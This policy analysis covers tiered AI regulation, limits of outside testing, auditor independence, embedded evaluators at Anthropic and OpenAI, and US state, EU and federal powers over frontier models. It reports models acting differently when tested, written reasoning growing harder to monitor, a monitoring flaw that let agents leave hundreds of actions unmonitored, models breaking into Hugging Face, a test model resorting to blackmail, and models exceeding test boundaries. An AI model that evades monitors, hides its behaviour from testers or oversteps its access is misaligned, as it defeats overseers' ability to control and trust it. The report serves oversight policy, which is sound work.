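| Laboratory model | Compute above 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards for internal use and against theft | None before release |
| Open-weight model | Compute above 10^24 FLOP | Limits on publishing the weights, if the danger is serious enough | Duties for firms that use it in consequential decisions |

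None of the five systems is now outside the law. But nobody could find everyone who runs a copy of the open-weight model, so it has to be tested before publication. The design would also not cover military systems if legislators exempted them from the floor.

### Scarce experts and small developers

The best argument for tiers is that too few people can examine AI systems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier safety evaluation. If they had to give every model equal attention, they could not examine any of them well. The index of 57 biological tools shows how sorting helps, since 29 were neither Red nor Amber and experts could leave those until later.

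Tiers also spare small developers routine paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of American workplace-safety rules, which let businesses with ten or fewer employees skip certain injury logs. But even these businesses must report a worker's death to the safety agency within eight hours, so they remain under its authority. The floor would work much the same way for AI.

### A continuous risk with a line through it

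Risk rises gradually, but a legal threshold can separate nearly identical systems. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that all thresholds have this flaw. A mistake has the worst consequences when duties rise steeply at a single threshold.

Bank supervision shows how tiers can fail. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below that threshold, with about $209 billion, when it failed in March 2023, yet the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. The Federal Reserve could legally have imposed stricter rules on banks of that size, but had chosen lighter ones.

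Judging every system individually would avoid the need for cutoffs between tiers, but it would require many more experts and leave companies unsure of their duties. It seems better to use several tiers with small differences between them, so that misplacing a system does less harm, and to let officials move a system up or down. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt companies that the rules cover unnecessarily. The bank's failure shows that officials also have to be willing to move a company into a stricter tier.

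### Staying just below the threshold

Companies respond to thresholds. France has far more firms with 49 employees than one would expect, because many labour-law duties begin at 50. AI developers have more ways to stay below a threshold, because they can dispute what to count as well as change what they do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) finds that there is still no standard method for deciding which activities count towards a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the same work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point.

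How much it matters that a company stays just under a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. Under the American Clean Air Act, some plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. A plant that keeps its emissions to 99 tons to avoid the permit has at least limited its pollution, but a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under a 10^26 threshold has not necessarily made a safer model, because compute is only an indirect measure of danger.

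A company could try to escape a trigger based on company size by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking regulators, who prevent this by looking at whether one owner controls several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be especially obvious in AI, since so few companies are at the frontier. That is plausible for the leaders but less so for the many developers near a lower threshold. The layered design also reduces the incentive to evade, because a developer that stays below one trigger may still meet another and is always subject to the floor.

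### The top tier as a privilege

Heavy duties can protect the companies that can afford them from competition. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might abandon a product if they could not manage even a basic audit. Top-tier status can also be an advantage. Investors have lent to the largest banks at lower interest rates because they expected governments to rescue those banks, and customers might similarly prefer an AI company that the government treats as too important to fail.

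Medical-device regulation offers a partial answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges more than half a million dollars to review an application for a device in the highest-risk class. It cuts the fee by three-quarters for companies with sales of up to $100 million, and waives it for the first application from a company with sales of up to $30 million. These companies still have to show that their devices are safe and effective. An AI authority could likewise pay for a small developer's capability test without making the test easier.

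Fees are only part of the cost, though. Trials of a device can cost millions, and so can good security for model weights. The privilege would also be much greater if only licensed companies could possess powerful models, which is the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A duty to test and report keeps out fewer companies than a licence does, so legislators should need stronger evidence before they require a licence.

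### The bottom tier as a seal of approval

One risk of tiers is that people may assume a system with few duties is safe. Medical devices carry the same risk. The FDA lets many middle-tier devices onto the market because they are similar to earlier ones, often without a clinical trial. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold a metal hip implant in the United States this way. In 2010 it recalled its ASR hips, which about 93,000 people worldwide had received, after too many recipients needed repeat surgery.

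American rules forbid medical device makers from suggesting that registering with the FDA amounts to official approval, and an AI law could ban similar claims. RAND says the risk calculator it plans for developers of biological tools will not be a safety certificate. But many users will never read such a disclaimer, so the name of the tier matters too. An authority could call the bottom tier "not examined" instead of "low risk", which would be more accurate for most systems in it.

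It should also move systems to a higher tier when incident reports show that their original classification was too low. The FDA did this with metal-on-metal hip implants by requiring makers to submit full safety evidence, but not until 2016, six years after DePuy's recall.

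## Can outsiders assess the most capable systems?

An authority can put a system in the right tier only if somebody it trusts can assess that system. Otherwise a developer may file every document on time and its model still be exempt in practice, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the documents are true. The problem is worst for the most capable models, because they are the hardest to test and many of the people who can test them work for their developers.

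### Tests that run out

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR says it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. METR got three incompatible figures when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later broke into Hugging Face.

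Longer tests are expensive. To establish that a task takes 40 hours, someone has to pay skilled people to spend a week on it. Twenty such tasks with three people each would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person, and the next model might complete them easily. Using fewer tasks makes the results imprecise. If a model completes eight out of ten long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

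Clean safety tests also prove less than they seem to. Suppose a model does something forbidden with probability *p* each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)^n

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. If the developer's agents do 100,000 jobs a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 forbidden acts a day. A tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out more than one a day. OpenAI's finding that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in its tests has the same limitation.

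The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Joint research by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do it, but a model may learn to spot tests without anyone intending it.

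Testers can sometimes learn more by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But OpenAI has reported that Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, so this evidence may be weakening along with the tests.

Poor tests can exaggerate danger too. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute's complaints included anecdotal evidence, missing control conditions and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers deliberately closed off a model's other options until it resorted to blackmail. The researchers behind such tests reply that the tests show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if it might never do so in ordinary use. That is a fair defence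 of the research, but a regulator who wants to know how often a model will behave this way needs a different test.

### What public institutes have to work with

Britain's institute, the American CAISI and the EU's AI Office are the main public bodies in Europe and the United States that might do this work. Britain launched its institute's forerunner in 2023 with £100 million, while Congress set aside at most $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on industrial policy or on parts of the AI Act unrelated to frontier models. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages $200 million a year, twenty times the American sum.

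Pay makes the gap harder to close. The British institute advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is generous for the civil service but modest for a leading AI laboratory.

The British and American institutes have the most experience of testing, but neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could give it less time with the next model. The AI Office can draw on the Commission's legal powers, but it relies on others for some of its expertise. METR, for example, lists technical assistance to the AI Office among its partnerships.

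Government weapons scientists hold classified knowledge that private testers can't buy, so they can judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct. A private tester might break the law by finding out.

### What outside testers found in 2026

With good access, small teams have found serious faults. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had one researcher working inside OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but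 the evaluators had not verified this.

Outsiders can also check a company's arguments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR judged that another Anthropic report, about the risks of automated AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about overall risk. Readers of the public report would have had trouble checking Anthropic's argument because it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

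Many agents working together are harder to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that the team lacked good methods for understanding what large groups of agents are doing. More days on site would have helped, but the team would still have lacked those methods.

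In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also seen its models act beyond a test's intended boundaries, partly because of how the tests were configured. An institute without the staff to contain a powerful model should not run it with lowered safeguards.

Most of these findings came from private organisations, which cannot make a developer act on them.

### Four levels of audit

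An audit examines more than a model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false picture of the rest. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the finding no longer applies.
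- Each part is safe by itself, but the parts are dangerous in combination.
- The public service is well protected, but thieves can reach the weights through the training computers.

They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates in the last column assume early investment.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
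|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of a model's inner workings; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | 2026 |
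| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

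At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules. Neither level would let the auditor rule out that the company has another, more dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies.

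The higher levels depend on compute accounting, which compares what a company's chips could have done with what it says they did. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% of full speed for 90 days:

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the company's declared projects add up to 2.6 × 10^26 operations, 5 × 10^25 are unaccounted for, enough for a training run at five times the EU's threshold. But if the chips ran at 33% of full speed, there is no gap. The auditor therefore needs usage records that the company cannot alter, but the tools for producing them are not ready.

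An audit also goes out of date. A certificate that lasted a year would cover several generations of models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. According to Mondaq, Governor Newsom signed two bills that day. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the same company in the past 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit and keep the records for ten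 years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must report every year on its methods and any funding that bears on its independence. A developer gets some legal benefit from using one, because the audit is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm caused by a model. This seems about right, since conclusive protection would let a company buy immunity with a weak audit, and no protection would remove one of the few incentives to commission a strict one.

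Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Illinois will require large developers to have one from 2028. California's laws could make voluntary audits more trustworthy, but a developer with something to hide can choose not to have one.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, could change that. It brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, so the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. It also asked the agency to work with national experts and make recommendations by 16 November 2026 on two subjects: whether these organisations should work inside frontier laboratories and check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 by Scott Singer and others, argues that California will have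 to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors in any case. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices on the understanding that someone will check them.

The 12-month limit on former staff may be inconvenient, because people in this small field change jobs often. *Trust but Verify* had one contributor who has since joined Anthropic, another who joined OpenAI, and a third who joined the California office that receives the companies' incident reports. These moves spread expertise, but they also mean that many auditors will have worked for a company they examine, or may hope to.

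### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. These pledges respond to a weakness in ordinary testing, which often examines only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

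As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. That worry is reasonable, but some of the facts that would help a rival also show how dangerous a model is.

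Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's, based on press reports and the terms set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

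| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Whether models try to subvert their controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers who can provide context |
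| What the company may keep out of reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Can evaluators explain the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR will also work at OpenAI on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

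OpenAI's arrangements give assessors less access than an employee has, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It has already agreed with Transluce on its intention to allow a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

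The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of these restrictions for public oversight, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no outside authority is on the list of recipients.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals will probably make other researchers at OpenAI more hesitant to volunteer awkward facts.

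Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. The company compared it to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners, while six people can review only a small part of a frontier laboratory's work. Bank inspectors also act under a law, whereas METR works at Anthropic's invitation, which the company could presumably end.

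### A standards body run by the industry

Auditors need a standard to check against, and three of the companies are planning to write one themselves. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

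Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a federal framework. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The safety organization the companies now plan would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. Some of them doubt that CAISI has the resources for the growing amount of testing that frontier models need.

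According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the new body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The plan for the AI body lacks this legal backing. The body could still set good technical standards, probably faster than a government would, but a company that disliked them could leave.

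It might also set standards that suit its founders. Some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-weight models. On current plans, the first round of assessments would leave out Meta and many of those developers, but they might later have to meet standards that their rivals wrote.

### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor whom a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer. Credit ratings provide good evidence that this matters. Investors originally paid rating agencies to assess how safe bonds were. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard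 & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Issuers paid the agencies for their ratings, but this was only part of the cause. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. Better incentives would not have fixed those models, and an AI auditor with better incentives would still need a way to measure a 100-hour task.

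Some AI evaluators avoid a conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, and Transluce is not charging OpenAI for its pilot. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that this can work. Anthropic does pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Accountants learned the same lesson from Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services.

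An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. A nonprofit that publishes harsh findings may lose that access, and with it much of its ability to do research. This pressure is harder to see than a fee and would not appear in any financial disclosure.

The proposed remedies try to take these decisions away from the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. From their third level upwards, someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's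 accreditation.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes can work. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some plants to get randomly assigned auditors, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

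AI has too few qualified auditors to assign them by a real lottery, and a second measurement is much harder when experts disagree about what to measure. But a public authority could collect a levy from large developers, use it to pay evaluators, and choose which accredited group evaluates each company. It could also guarantee evaluators access, so that a developer could not shut out a critic. Public staff could then spend their limited time repeating a few of the most important tests.

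## What can public authorities make AI developers do?

Authorities would need a law to impose a levy on developers or guarantee access for evaluators. Existing laws mostly let authorities demand documents. Far fewer let them test a model, and no American law written for AI lets them stop one. The European Commission has all three powers over general-purpose models and can also fine their developers, but it has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026.

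### Reports to three American states

Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". All three laws therefore share the main duties of California's SB 53, which requires risk frameworks and internal-use summaries from large frontier developers, and transparency and incident reports from every frontier developer.

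The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois column is based on the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, but its main dates and deadlines match the National Law Review's summary of the signed act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
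| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
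| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, list the 72-hour deadline as one of the marked differences between the act and California's law. The 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company gains no time by investigating slowly. But New York copied California's definition of an incident. If the attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition, as Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did, a shorter deadline would not have led to a report.

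New York's new office may matter more than the state's deadline. It can write rules requiring further reports, including on what happened after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. It can also charge its costs to the large developers, so it could pay for experts without competing for tax money. Large developers must register with the office and name their main owners and three people officials can contact. California keeps no such register and has to work out which companies its law covers.

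All three states let developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Nothing in SB 53 expressly entitles California's officials to read that full version, so they might need a formal investigation or a lawsuit to see it. The stronger protection is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company may choose how much to promise, but it may not lie about keeping its promises. (A false statement made reasonably and in good faith does not count.)

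Employees may know about a false statement long before officials do. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

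These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An engineer on another team has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Employees may safely report to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. That gap matters more now than it did in 2025. Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with evaluators, and this part of SB 53 might not protect someone in that position. Illinois has similar rules, while New York's act has none, so employees there have to rely on the state's labour law. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that deals mainly with internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to a summary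 of a blog post by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission can ask for information that a developer would not have volunteered. *Article 91*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the AI Act, says a request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and a deadline. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the office cannot judge whether a provider is meeting its obligations without reliable information. The Commission can fine a provider just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

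Under the American state laws, by contrast, officials mostly review the information they are sent. The European Commission could ask OpenAI how many of its agents ran without a monitor last month, but California could not easily use SB 53 to do so.

European officials still depend on developers to tell them when something has gone wrong. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of software for the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of the Australian health portal.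 The institute suggests interpreting the duty according to its purpose and giving companies more reason to report voluntarily. A clearer list of reportable events would probably help more, because company lawyers will usually advise against a report that the law may not require.

### Who may test a model

Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, or if the provider's documents do not settle whether the model complies. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission has set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

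According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the access under the draft of that regulation could include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and permission to inspect and modify it. Permission to modify is valuable because a tester who can retrain the model may find out what a thief could do with the weights, whereas one who can only send questions sees the model with its filters on. On paper, this access is deeper than what most of OpenAI's embedded assessors have, and a company cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. Its weakness is that few people at the AI Office could use it.

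Illinois will instead require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the company can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

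The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly means whether it followed the framework it wrote. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had substantially complied even if its framework was weak. The engrossed text also gives state officials access to the report "with redactions", so they may see little more than the public does. Even so, Illinois will be the first of the three states to give someone outside the company a legal right to check its claims.

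California's SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It lets the attorney general sue over a developer's false claim, but it gives no agency the right to enter a laboratory or run a test to discover that the claim is false. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and her colleagues, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi and her colleagues call it a first step, and they expect that the choices California makes now, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape its approach for years.

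### The federal government's 30 days

The federal government tests models by invitation. Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests and decide what level of hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
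2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

This service is useful to a company worried about what its model might do to a power grid. Government specialists know which systems are weakest, and early access gives hospitals and small banks time to repair their software. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, and the scheme fits that view.

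The scheme provides weak oversight because a developer can decline to take part, hand over a model for three days instead of thirty, or release it regardless of the test results. It also covers only hacking, and not other dangers such as helping someone make a pathogen. Because the tests are classified, voters cannot learn how a model did, and a company cannot check that officials judged it and its rivals by the same standard. Britain has no law on frontier models either, and its AI Security Institute tests them on similar terms but more openly.

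Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. It does not limit what officials can do under other laws, so it does not guarantee that the government will never block a release.

### Taking a model off the market

If the AI Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can go further than a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what it may request from a provider:

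- measures to comply with the Act's basic duties
- steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

A provider that refuses the Commission's request can be fined. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Oddly, the article sets a specific standard of evidence for ordering a safer design but not for a recall, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. EU courts would probably expect strong evidence for a recall too, because they require measures to be proportionate.

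Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. The Commission could make the developer of an open-weight model take down the official copy, but thousands of other copies would remain. Withdrawal also comes after release, unless the Commission acts on what a provider has told it during development.

China intervenes earlier. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under Chinese standards, companies are to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of its answers are acceptable. Much of what counts as unacceptable is political, including content that the authorities think undermines the state. China's system shows that a government can review many models before release,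 but it is also an example of what David Sacks fears such a review could become. The system also has a large exemption for models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China.

None of the three American state laws lets an authority block a release. New York came closest in 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. From 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without registering, but the penalty is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

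### Eighteen days without two Anthropic models

The US government can still halt access to a model without any AI law. In June 2026, the same month as Trump's voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department issued a national-security directive restricting foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Both went offline for 18 days. Online services seldom know their customers' citizenship, so an order to block foreign nationals can easily end up blocking everyone.

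Such an order has much weaker safeguards than those in the AI Act. Restrictions on foreign nationals' access to technology are normally based on export-control law, which does not require the Commerce Department to publish test results, hear the company first or consult independent experts. It also exempts most decisions from the court review that government agencies ordinarily face. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic argued successfully against the Pentagon. A judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures about four weeks after the Pentagon announced them, so a similarly quick ruling could come too late to shorten an 18-day shutdown.

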